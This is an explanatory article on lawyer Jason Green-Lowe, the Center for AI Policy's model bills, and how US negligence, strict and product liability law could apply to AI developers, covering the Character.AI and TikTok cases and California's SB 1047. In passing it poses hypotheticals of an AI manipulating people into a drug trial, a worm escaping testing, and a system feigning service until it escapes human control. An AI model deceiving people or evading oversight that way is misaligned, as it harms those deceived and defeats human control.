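# Jason Green-Lowe on legal liability for AI developers

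## Who Jason Green-Lowe is and how US law assigns blame for harm

Jason Green-Lowe is a lawyer and former product safety litigator who led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group. CAIP wanted Congress to regulate the most capable AI systems and to make their developers pay when those systems cause harm. In a 2025 appeal for donations, Green-Lowe recalled that after graduating from Harvard Law School in 2010, he worked at small firms representing people with grievances over injuries, firings and evictions. The work gave him a sense of how many loopholes can keep a law from delivering justice, and he tried to write CAIP's model bills with as few as possible to make AI safety law easier for future litigators to enforce. He also worked as a compliance counselor, helping homeless shelters deal with federal rules, which left him disliking red tape. He is now a senior research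 manager at MATS, where he helps scholars with policy and governance research, according to his MATS staff profile, *Jason Green-Lowe*.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers. Green-Lowe joined as legislative director, responsible for the model legislation, and later took over the organization. By spring 2025 the group had counted 406 meetings with congressional offices, with an average staff of about six. Its *Model Legislation* acknowledges job loss, bias and invasion of privacy as real problems, but the group claimed expertise only in catastrophic risks, meaning those that "could kill millions of people or cause civilization to collapse". Its examples were terrorists using AI to build biological weapons, AI setting off all-out war, and AI systems escaping human control. CAIP has since closed for lack of funds.

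A government can act on such dangers before a developer releases a system, through permits and mandatory audits, or after the system has done harm, through liability. US drug regulation already combines the two, as the law professor Sharkey (2024) points out in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug before anyone may sell it, and patients whom the drug injures can still sue the manufacturer. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wanted the same combination for AI from the beginning. Its founding announcement proposed federal licensing of advanced systems together with "strict liability for extreme model harms", and its model bills of 2024 and 2025 both paired oversight before release with changes to liability law.

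Green-Lowe wants both because, he wrote, the government will never know everything worth knowing about the risks of a private company's AI, or which strategies would best reduce them. A company that stands to lose money in a catastrophe, even when it holds a permit, has a motive to use what it knows. This argument works only if the permit does not cancel the liability. Under ordinary US law it does not, because courts generally treat compliance with regulations as evidence of care, and a defendant who complied with every rule can still lose.

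### Negligence

Tort law lets people sue for harm done to them outside any contract. In the United States it is mostly state law. Judges have built it up case by case, and legislatures can change it by statute. Its default rule is negligence, or liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff has to prove that duty, breach, causation and damage are each more likely than not.

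Duty is usually easy to establish. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes a modern trend among judges toward a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, so defendants seldom contest it. Breach means failing to do what a reasonably prudent person would have done, and a jury normally decides whether it occurred. The standard is objective, so an unpaid hobbyist who builds models has to know what any prudent modeler would know, and a company cannot excuse itself by following industry practice if the whole industry falls short of that standard. But nobody has to adopt research that is not yet well established. Breaking a safety statute can itself count as breach, which is one way that rules made before a model's release can affect lawsuits afterward.

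To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The plaintiff must also show that the link between the two is not too remote or unforeseeable, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. A developer might argue that a user hijacked the system with malicious prompts and so broke the link. Choi answers that courts have sometimes found hijackers foreseeable. He finds it less convincing to argue that the AI model itself is an independent actor that breaks the link, because the developer still released a volatile system without proper controls.

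Damage means an actual injury, normally to a person's body or property. Lost profits alone usually do not qualify. Risk does not qualify either. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but owes no one compensation. This is a serious gap for a group worried about catastrophes, because a developer that takes risks with public safety but causes no damage has committed no tort.

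### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. The two grounds for strict liability relevant here are abnormally dangerous activities and defective products.

Storing explosives in a populated area and keeping wild animals are standard examples of abnormally dangerous activities. To decide whether another activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) say that building a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, might qualify because few firms do it and the risks could become unusually large. They add that it might not, because judges hesitate to recognize new abnormally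 dangerous activities and typically refuse to apply the doctrine to dangerous objects that have already left the maker's hands. The second reason would be especially important where a developer has published a model for anyone to download.

Product liability developed alongside mass manufacturing. Early in the twentieth century, as Sharkey recounts, *MacPherson v. Buick* allowed people injured by a car to sue its manufacturer even though they had bought nothing from it directly. By the middle of the century, courts were holding manufacturers liable for defective goods no matter how careful they had been. The typical case was a soda bottle that exploded because of a hairline fracture, which is a manufacturing defect because the bottle did not match its intended design. Later plaintiffs more often complained about the design itself or a missing warning, and for these claims most courts moved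 back toward a reasonableness standard. They weigh a design's benefits against its risks, and some require the plaintiff to identify a safer alternative that would have kept the benefits. A chatbot that gives dangerous answers is more like a badly designed product than a cracked bottle, so "strict" product liability for AI may in practice be closer to a reasonableness standard.

The usual argument for strict liability is close to Green-Lowe's argument for liability in general. If the developer knows best how to prevent harm, making it pay for all harm forces it to use that knowledge. Choi accepts the logic but doubts that developers have this knowledge. If they don't know how to prevent the harm at reasonable cost, strict liability merely penalizes releasing AI, which only people who think AI is not ready for release should want. Van der Merwe and colleagues add an argument for strict liability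 and one against it. Under negligence law, a company may be tempted not to investigate or document its own risks, because the records could later help a plaintiff. Strict liability for certain risks would remove that temptation. But AI also brings benefits that developers cannot charge for, and a developer that pays for all the harm while capturing only some of the benefits may hold back products that would make society better off.

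### Who pays, how much, and who may sue

Suppose an AI model and a plug-in (an add-on made by another firm) together cause a loss of $100 million. A jury assigns 30 percent of the blame to the model's developer and 70 percent to the plug-in maker, which has only $1 million. If each owes only its own share, the victims collect $31 million and bear the other $69 million. Under joint and several liability, they may collect the whole $100 million from the developer, which can then try to recover some of it from the plug-in maker. Green-Lowe wanted this rule so that developers could not escape liability by "delegating" responsibility to partners with too little capital to pay. Someone has to absorb the insolvent firm's part, and the rule puts that loss on a company that helped cause the harm rather than on the victims, even though the company then pays for more than its share of the fault.

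Punitive damages are money awarded beyond the victim's loss, to punish and deter. Courts generally reserve them for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness. They matter for AI partly because many victims will never sue. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe. If only one victim in five brings a claim, a developer that owes only compensation pays for only a fifth of the harm it has caused, and punitive damages can make up some of the difference.

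A private right of action lets injured people sue under a statute. Without one, enforcement depends on government officials, who may lack the staff or the will to pursue a violation. CAIP's 2025 model bill allowed suits by the federal government and, within limits, by private groups.

### What developers face without a new statute

A frontier developer can lose a lawsuit under existing law. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm during testing. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The general duty of care already covers this, and the company would plausibly be liable if it had not taken reasonable precautions. They think a developer would also plausibly be liable if it released a model without checking how criminals might misuse it, though they expect states to differ on this, as states have on whether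 gun manufacturers are liable for shootings.

The harder task for a plaintiff is to identify the precaution a developer should have taken. Choi notes that software engineers have argued for years over what counts as reasonable development practice, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. Early standards for AI did not settle the matter. The risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, left the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. Choi is somewhat optimistic, since commercial developers use fairly similar methods and the field is small enough to converge on standards. In the meantime, he suggests judging AI developers as courts judge doctors, by the customs of their profession. That would catch flagrant misconduct, but a developer would be fairly safe from liability as long as a respectable part of the field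 did the same thing, and CAIP's complaint was that the field as a whole was moving too fast.

Plaintiffs can also sue under product liability law, but only if an AI model counts as a "product". Van der Merwe and colleagues surveyed the thin case law in 2024 and found that courts most often did not treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical object. Courts have long distinguished things from ideas. One federal appeals court refused to treat a guide to wild mushrooms as a product after readers fell badly ill, but accepted that an aeronautical chart could be one. A chatbot's answer could resemble either. Sharkey argues that courts should ask whether something is mass-produced and able to cause widespread harm, rather than whether it is tangible. Under that test, a general chatbot sold to millions looks like a product, while a system tuned to imitate the work of a single law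 firm looks more like a service.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The question reached a federal court in Florida after 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The company's app, Character.AI, let users talk with chatbots that played fictional people, and Garcia alleged that her son had become dependent on them. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), allowed most of her claims to go forward. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether Garcia would win.

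On negligence, the court found that the defendants had a duty because releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. On product liability, it treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia complained of its design, such as the failure to check users' ages or the programming of characters to imitate human mannerisms, but not where she complained of the ideas and expressions in the conversations. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because the alleged harm came from the words. The court's answer was that the design defects had made those conversations possible. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the court declined to hold, at that point, that the output was speech.

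Google stayed in the case too. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app needed Google's cloud services to run. The court held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component and for aiding and abetting. Sharkey had suggested months earlier that developers of general-purpose models could face this kind of component liability for what others build on their models.

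A guest commentator in AI Frontiers called the suit itself "unquestionably warranted" but thought it was too early to rely heavily on tort law while judges lacked technical expertise and norms around AI were still forming. The article, *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), was published two weeks after the ruling.

In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle this and other families' suits, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or, for good cause, reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The parties did not disclose the terms, Dawn reported. No jury decided whether the design was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling on products,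 so it remains one trial judge's preliminary view. Most viable tort claims settle, which is one reason the law on AI develops slowly.

In October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. It had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney for its assets, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high development costs and, in a statement that Dupré (2026) quoted in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A family that won a large verdict against it now would have to join the other creditors, unless a richer defendant such as Google also had to pay. Joint and several liability is meant for that situation, but it cannot help when the loss exceeds the combined wealth of all the defendants. The disasters that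 concerned CAIP could easily be that large. Van der Merwe and colleagues favor using both liability and regulation, but for reasons like this they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

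## The 2024 model bill and its liability rules

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) released its first model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, on April 9, 2024. In the press release, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Green-Lowe justified the bill by saying that private AI companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully" and that the leading developers had acknowledged this. He concluded that Congress had to regulate advanced AI and that the government had to be ready to step in quickly in an emergency. The same premise supports liability, but Green-Lowe did not make that argument in the release. CAIP's list of key provisions covered liability in one line, as "civil and criminal liability measures for non-compliance or misuse of AI systems".

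Section 14, which set the rules for civil liability, was much broader than that line suggests. This account of the bill's terms relies on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading in *RTFB*, not the bill's text.

### Permits and insurance

The bill would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern. At first, computing power separated the two lowest tiers. If training used fewer than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic), the developer had no obligations. Above that threshold, it had to register its training plan and test the system every month. If the system scored 80 percent on any of a set of benchmarks, it became high-concern and training had to stop. High-concern systems needed separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights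 (the numbers that store what it has learned) and deployment. The agency would write the rules for the top tier later. The bill required it to consider, among other things, whether the developer had mathematical proof that the system was safe, and Mowshowitz took this to mean that nobody could deploy such a system any time soon.

Section 8 let the agency require liability insurance as a condition of approving a permit. An applicant's plan for getting insurance, or for reducing the risk in some other way, also counted toward its score. Insurance can help pay a judgment that the developer could not pay alone, and it gives the insurer a reason to find out how dangerous a system is before setting a premium. Mowshowitz welcomed the requirement, but Green-Lowe later conceded that CAIP had never worked out how much coverage to demand, how large the deductible could be or which harms an insurer could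 exclude.

### Section 14, clause by clause

Section 14 began with a duty of care for AI developers. This would probably have changed little, since judges usually find such a duty anyway, but plaintiffs would not have had to argue for it.

The bill also made developers strictly liable, with an exception for bona fide error. Mowshowitz does not say how broad the exception was. Under the bona fide error exception in the federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a debt collector can escape liability by proving that a violation was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. An exception that broad would bring strict liability for AI close to negligence, though the developer would have to prove its own care. If the exception covered only clerical errors, such as a mistake in a permit filing, liability would stay strict.

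Liability was joint and several, both injured people and the government could sue, and courts could add punitive damages.

Finally, the bill ruled out two defenses. A developer could not defend itself on the ground that its model was open source, though under ordinary law it might at least have argued that it no longer controlled the model. Nor could a developer argue that it had been unable to foresee the model's misalignment, meaning that the model pursued aims its developer did not intend. This clause went beyond the usual form of strict liability. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also served on CAIP's board, writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers all the *foreseeable* harms that arise from the danger.

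"All the liability bingo cards should be full," Mowshowitz wrote.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, is narrower than the 2024 bill. It too imposes strict, joint and several liability, and it bars the defense that an AI model acted unexpectedly. But it applies only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year, and only to frontier developers, not to the businesses and people who use their models. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, it covers only reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release. It has no permit system and no exception for bona fide error. It also voids contracts that make other companies cover a developer's liability, which addresses the same kind of "delegating" that worried Green-Lowe.

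### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 billion in harm, which is an expected loss of $20 million. A precaution that would remove the risk costs $30 million. One common test of negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, and by that test the developer can skip this one without being negligent. If the harm then happens, the victims may get nothing under a negligence rule, while under strict liability the developer owes them $2 billion.

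Strict liability would not persuade this developer to buy the precaution, because it would cost $30 million and avoid only $20 million in expected liability. But it could change whether the developer releases the model. If the release would earn only $15 million, the developer would go ahead under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. Strict liability would also give the developer a reason to look for a cheaper precaution.

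Suppose the harm happens, a court finds the developer 30 percent responsible, and everyone else who shares the blame is insolvent. The victims collect $600 million if each party owes only its own share, and up to $2 billion under joint and several liability. But if the developer has only $1.2 billion, the victims can collect no more than that and bear the other $800 million.

The shortfall also weakens the developer's incentive to be careful. If the developer can lose at most $1.2 billion, a 1 percent risk costs it $12 million on average instead of $20 million. It would then turn down a $15 million precaution that is worth the price to society as a whole.

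### Catastrophes that nobody can pay for

An AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Past that point, the company would have no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster got, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. This is the main objection to relying on liability for the disasters CAIP had in mind, and Weil accepts it.

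Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took, because a system that would deceive people against its developer's wishes might have done far more harm in another setting.

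This works better when such warnings are more frequent. Weil calculates that with 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the maximum insurable loss, but with only ten warnings, they can account for one only ten times as large. To charge developers in advance for a $10 trillion catastrophe (another invented figure), courts would have to collect $10 billion per warning if there were 1,000 warnings, or $1 trillion per warning if there were ten, which is more than almost any company could pay.

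The systems that matter most may give few warnings. Weil notes that a system with more awareness of its situation might pretend to serve its users until it could escape human control. If warnings are rare, he would consider a backstop like the approval process for new drugs. The permits in the 2024 model bill were such a backstop, although Weil doubts that regulators can write rules that ensure frontier AI is safe, short of banning models above a certain level of capability.

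Weil's proposal would probably need a statute, too. He has acknowledged that it asks a lot of courts to drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness and to charge developers for disasters that never happened. The 2024 model bill allowed punitive damages, but Mowshowitz mentions no instruction to calculate them Weil's way. Without one, the bill would have relied mostly on its permits and insurance requirement to address harms too large for developers to pay for.

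### The case for negligence instead

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks the risk of insolvency is a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, the safer choice might persuade a jury that the company had taken reasonable care, and so save it from bankruptcy.

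The logic is sound, but the incentive may be too weak. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in harm. It can choose among three levels of safety:

| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
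| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive measures. Based on his costs and risks, this can work for the advanced measures, which cost $40 million more than the basic ones but would save the developer an expected $50 million if they freed it from liability. The comprehensive measures would be far better for society, but they cost $190 million more than the basic ones and could never save the developer more than the same $50 million, so a purely self-interested company would not buy them under either rule.

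Ramakrishnan also disagrees with Weil about what a negligence case can cover. Weil argues that courts examine conduct too narrowly. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. He argues that a developer that does all the standard testing will probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court, for example, has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

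He also says he could find no case in which an AI developer had answered a lawsuit over its model's dangerous behavior by arguing that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have argued that they took reasonable precautions. So the clause in the 2024 model bill that ruled out unforeseeable misalignment as a defense may have mattered less in practice than its wording suggests.

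Victims still have to prove carelessness under a negligence rule, which can be expensive. Ramakrishnan would make this easier when a model malfunctions in an obvious way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. The jury could then infer negligence from the model's behavior alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. If the bona fide error exception in CAIP's bill was broad, the two proposals would have nearly the same effect in such cases.

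Strict liability and negligence would differ more in cases of misuse. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers of computer systems. Strict liability makes the developer liable for the attacks without counting the attacks its model prevented, while a jury in a negligence case can weigh both.

Both rules raise the worry that liability discourages companies from investigating their own risks. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing for AI because the public depends so heavily on developers to discover what could go wrong. He thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem at most, since evidence that a company knew about a danger could still lead to punitive damages. CAIP's bill included both strict liability and punitive damages, so it would have kept some of this problem.

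The bill's permit system was a fairly good answer to the remaining concerns, because a company that avoided learning about its risks would have had trouble getting a permit. The agency would have scored an application to train a high-concern system partly on how well the developer could predict the system's capabilities, explain why they were safe, and report surprises to the government. It could also have required outside audits, and the bill would have made knowingly submitting false statements a felony.

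Ramakrishnan recommends a similar combination, in which the law requires developers to investigate and reduce their risks and gives independent parties the power to check that they have done so. He has changed his mind since 2024, when he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and suggested that more prescriptive rules might be premature. By 2026 he thought that "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging". He now accepts pairing liability with regulation, and his remaining disagreement with CAIP's approach is over strict liability.

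### The critics and Green-Lowe's reply

Mowshowitz supported strict civil liability in principle. He thought the price in this bill "seems set maximally high, at least within the range of sanity", and that a compromise would be wise, though he noted that he was not a legal expert and that model bills tend to ask for a lot. He also worried that the permit rules left so much to the agency's judgment that it could favor insiders or turn down companies it disliked. Overall, he found the bill serious and thoughtful.

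In the comments on the LessWrong version of the review, *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, one reader estimated that the draft contained at least 50 measures with no precedent in federal legislation. The reader argued that trying them all at once would create too many points of failure, and that enacting the bill would almost certainly do more harm than good. Another reader thought that a complete bill was worth having ready in case a disaster changed what Congress was willing to pass, and that a watered-down one would have made CAIP like any other lobbying group.

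Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, rejected the whole approach. In the *Reason* article *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, he called the bill "shocking in its authoritarianism". He objected to permits for developing software, a registry of AI chips backed by criminal penalties, and emergency powers that would let one official shut down the frontier AI industry for six months. He also wrote that open-source projects would have to verify every user's identity. Chilson discussed the bill's criminal penalties but not its civil liability rules. The bill had no sponsor in Congress at the time.

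In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, dated July 8, Green-Lowe (2024) called the article "deeply misleading" and made three corrections. He wrote that the bill exempted harmless systems such as weather forecasting models. He said it also exempted open-source projects from the application fees and told regulators to apply the safety rules fairly to them. He added that the emergency powers would lapse after two months, not six, unless the president approved them.

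The first two corrections go somewhat further than Mowshowitz's reading supports. He describes a fast-track form of less than two pages for weather forecasting and similar uses, which is a light burden but not quite an exemption. On open source, he thought a high-concern model with public weights would fail most of the deployment criteria even if the agency applied them fairly, because its developer could not trace its users, prevent dangerous modifications or shut it down.

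Green-Lowe's letter deals only with scope, open source and emergency powers. He did not mention civil liability, even though the rule that open source was no defense bears on whether the bill treated open projects fairly. Chilson had not raised the subject, so Green-Lowe had no need to address it. But he did not explain in either the letter or the April press release why CAIP had chosen strict liability over negligence, or how liability could deter a disaster too large for any developer to pay for.

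## The TikTok ruling and California's SB 1047

On August 27, 2024, a federal appeals court narrowed a liability shield by ruling that a mother could sue TikTok over her daughter's death. Green-Lowe wrote about the case the following week. That autumn he and CAIP also campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed new safety duties on developers of frontier models. Both the ruling and the bill gave him a chance to argue for liability.

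### Anderson v. TikTok

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's algorithm put a "Blackout Challenge" video on her For You Page, the app's personalized feed. Such videos encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. Nylah tried it and died. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued TikTok and its parent company for negligence and strict product liability. She alleged that TikTok knew that its algorithm was sending the challenge to children and that several had already died. A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online services from suits over content supplied by others. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, revived the claims about the algorithm.

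Section 230 grew out of two lawsuits over online forums. In 1991 a court compared CompuServe, which did not screen its users' posts, to a library, and held that the company was liable for a defamatory post only if it knew or should have known about the post. In 1995 another court held that Prodigy, which screened posts to keep its service family-friendly, was as responsible for them as a newspaper is for what it prints. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not screening posts. Congress responded by forbidding courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Most courts then read the provision broadly and protected services even after the services learned that a post was harmful.

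All three judges in Anderson's case agreed that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations, but they disagreed about why. Judge Patty Shwartz, writing for herself and one colleague, relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided that summer. The Court had said that a platform that compiles other people's posts according to its own editorial judgments creates its own expressive product, which the First Amendment protects. Shwartz reasoned that if the feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230. Because Anderson was suing over the recommendation, Section 230 did not apply. TikTok had made it easier to apply *NetChoice* by conceding that the algorithm Anderson described was indistinguishable from those in that case.

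Judge Paul Matey instead argued from the history that Congress had meant to protect companies only for hosting what others post. In his view, Anderson could sue TikTok both for recommending the videos and for continuing to host them once it knew they were killing children.

Tom McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agreed that Section 230 should not block the suit but disagreed with the majority's reasoning. Goldman, in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, objected that the Supreme Court opinion at the center of the ruling never mentions Section 230. This is a serious weakness because choosing and arranging other people's work is much of what a publisher does, and Section 230 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of that work. Matey's argument avoids the problem because it doesn't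 depend on the First Amendment.

### Green-Lowe's essay

The Center for AI Policy published Green-Lowe's response, *TikTok Lawsuit Highlights the Growing Power of AI* (2024), on September 4 and lists it on his profile page.

Green-Lowe began by saying that the judges distinguished between passive algorithms, which recommend videos like those a user has already watched, and active ones, which choose videos based on the user's age and demographics. By his account, the judges said that Section 230 would protect a purely passive algorithm but not TikTok's.

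Green-Lowe stated a rule on a question the court had left open. The majority noted that TikTok's algorithm used age and demographics as well as online behavior, and that the Supreme Court had declined to address algorithms that respond "solely to how users act online". But it expressly left open whether such algorithms produce a platform's own speech, and whether Section 230 protects the results of a user's search. Green-Lowe also quoted a line about TikTok's "targeted recommendations of videos it knew were harmful" as the court's, but it came from Matey's separate opinion. Matey's reasoning does not depend on whether an algorithm uses a child's age or her viewing history.

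Green-Lowe argued that Congress wrote Section 230 for bulletin boards such as AOL and Prodigy, which might remove the most offensive posts but were not in the business of recommending content. Today, he said, algorithms choose most of what people see, often without their noticing. Matey's view is similar, but Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Christopher Cox, who drafted the law, dispute it. Huddleston notes in *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* that they told the Supreme Court that recommendation algorithms existed at the time and that they believed the law covered such algorithms.

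Finally, he argued that the algorithm that showed Nylah the video did not understand child psychology and had no sense of shame. If a "careless trainer" tells an AI system to maximize advertising revenue, he wrote, it will do so even if that means killing some of its customers.

This step is hard to reconcile with the distinction he started from. An algorithm that maximizes viewing time by showing users more of whatever they watch, without any standards for content, is the amoral system he feared. It is also the passive kind he thought Section 230 protected, so a company that used more judgment about what children should see would have a weaker claim to that protection.

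Green-Lowe concluded that before AI takes over health care, the power grid and the stock market, the government should set "some minimum safety standards" to ensure that developers train powerful systems well enough not to kill their customers. He did not ask for a new liability rule, although a developer who trains a system carelessly is an obvious target for a negligence suit and CAIP had proposed strict liability for AI developers five months earlier.

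### The shield since 2024

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, as MediaPost reported in *Court Won't Reconsider Decision Narrowing TikTok's Section 230 Protections*, and TikTok chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court. The suit went back to the trial court, where Anderson still had to prove that TikTok had broken state tort law.

Not all courts have followed the Third Circuit. Matthew Bergman (2026), in *Prepared Written Testimony of Matthew Bergman*, told a Senate committee that the Fourth Circuit had barred negligence and product liability claims against Facebook because they were too closely tied to its role as a publisher. Bergman represents families suing social media companies and wants Congress to narrow Section 230. In October 2025 the Supreme Court rejected an appeal involving the dating app Grindr that could have clarified the law, according to PYMNTS's *US Supreme Court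 Rejects Appeal Challenging Tech Industry's Section 230 Shield* (2025).

Plaintiffs have had more success when they sue over an app's design. The law firm Benesch describes a California case in which the court struck out claims about blackout challenges but allowed claims about addictive features such as endless scrolling, which affect users whatever the videos contain. In March 2026, plaintiffs won verdicts against social media companies for harm to minors in state courts in California and New Mexico, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

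In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, dismissed early appeals by Meta and TikTok. It held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued, according to MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). A company that fails to get a suit dismissed under Section 230 may therefore have to go through a trial before it can appeal on that ground.

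Whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes is less settled. Huddleston says that the law's authors have not made their position on generative AI clear, though she cites a *Marketplace* report headlined "Section 230 Co-Author Says the Law Doesn't Protect AI Chatbots". The law's wording favors plaintiffs. The law protects a service only for information from another "information content provider", a term it defines to include anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information. A developer whose model composes an answer seems at least partly responsible for it. The developer has a better argument when the model quotes a web page, or when the answer resembles the search results that the Third Circuit declined to rule on.

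Developers who claim that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as their own speech will find it harder to argue that somebody else provided it.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Section 230 matters only if developers have a legal duty that it could protect them from being sued over. SB 1047 would have put such a duty into California law for the largest developers. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. A RAND researcher told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system met both conditions.

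Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, reviewed an early version of the bill that May. That version required developers to be able to shut a model down and to write a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harms. These included helping someone build weapons of mass destruction and enabling crimes that caused at least $500 million in damage. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the legislature had amended the bill "substantially" in August, but they still opposed it. The final version required reasonable care instead of reasonable assurance.

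Negligence law already requires reasonable care, so SB 1047's main additions were specific safety measures and a public enforcer. The bill would have let California's attorney general ask a court to stop a violation that posed an imminent threat to the public. Ordinary tort law has no equivalent for a developer that takes risks but has not yet hurt anyone. The version Weil reviewed also allowed compensatory damages, punitive damages and shutdown orders after actual harm. Injured people would still have had to sue under ordinary tort law, whereas CAIP's 2024 model bill would have let them sue under the statute.

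The early version also capped civil penalties at 10 percent of the model's training cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model with $100 million in such costs, the first penalty could not exceed $10 million, even if the model had helped cause $500 million in damage. Weil objected that training cost is easy to measure but may have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

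Weil's main complaint was that the bill did not impose strict liability. A developer that wrongly but reasonably concluded that its model had no dangerous capabilities would not have violated the law. If a developer adopted every safeguard known at the time and a catastrophe still happened, the attorney general would struggle to prove that it should have done more. Weil wanted developers to pay in both cases, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe and a developer that only has to meet the current standard has little reason to improve on it. The change to reasonable care did not resolve this objection, since a careful developer would still owe nothing.

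Opponents described the bill as much harsher. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) compared it to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with the engine, and then holding the designer "automatically liable" for any harm. That comparison fits strict liability better than a duty of reasonable care. CCIA had a stronger point about modified models. A third party might train a model further on data about biological weapons that the developer had never used, and it is hard to say in advance how much of this a careful developer should anticipate.

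### CAIP's campaign and the veto

On September 3, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published a letter supporting the bill, organized with Public Citizen and three other groups, in *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (2024). According to CAIP's summary, the letter called the bill "remarkably light-touch" and rebutted claims that it was too early to regulate AI and that the bill would hurt innovation, startups and open-source developers. On startups, it replied that the bill covered only companies spending more than $100 million on training a model. The summary does not mention liability.

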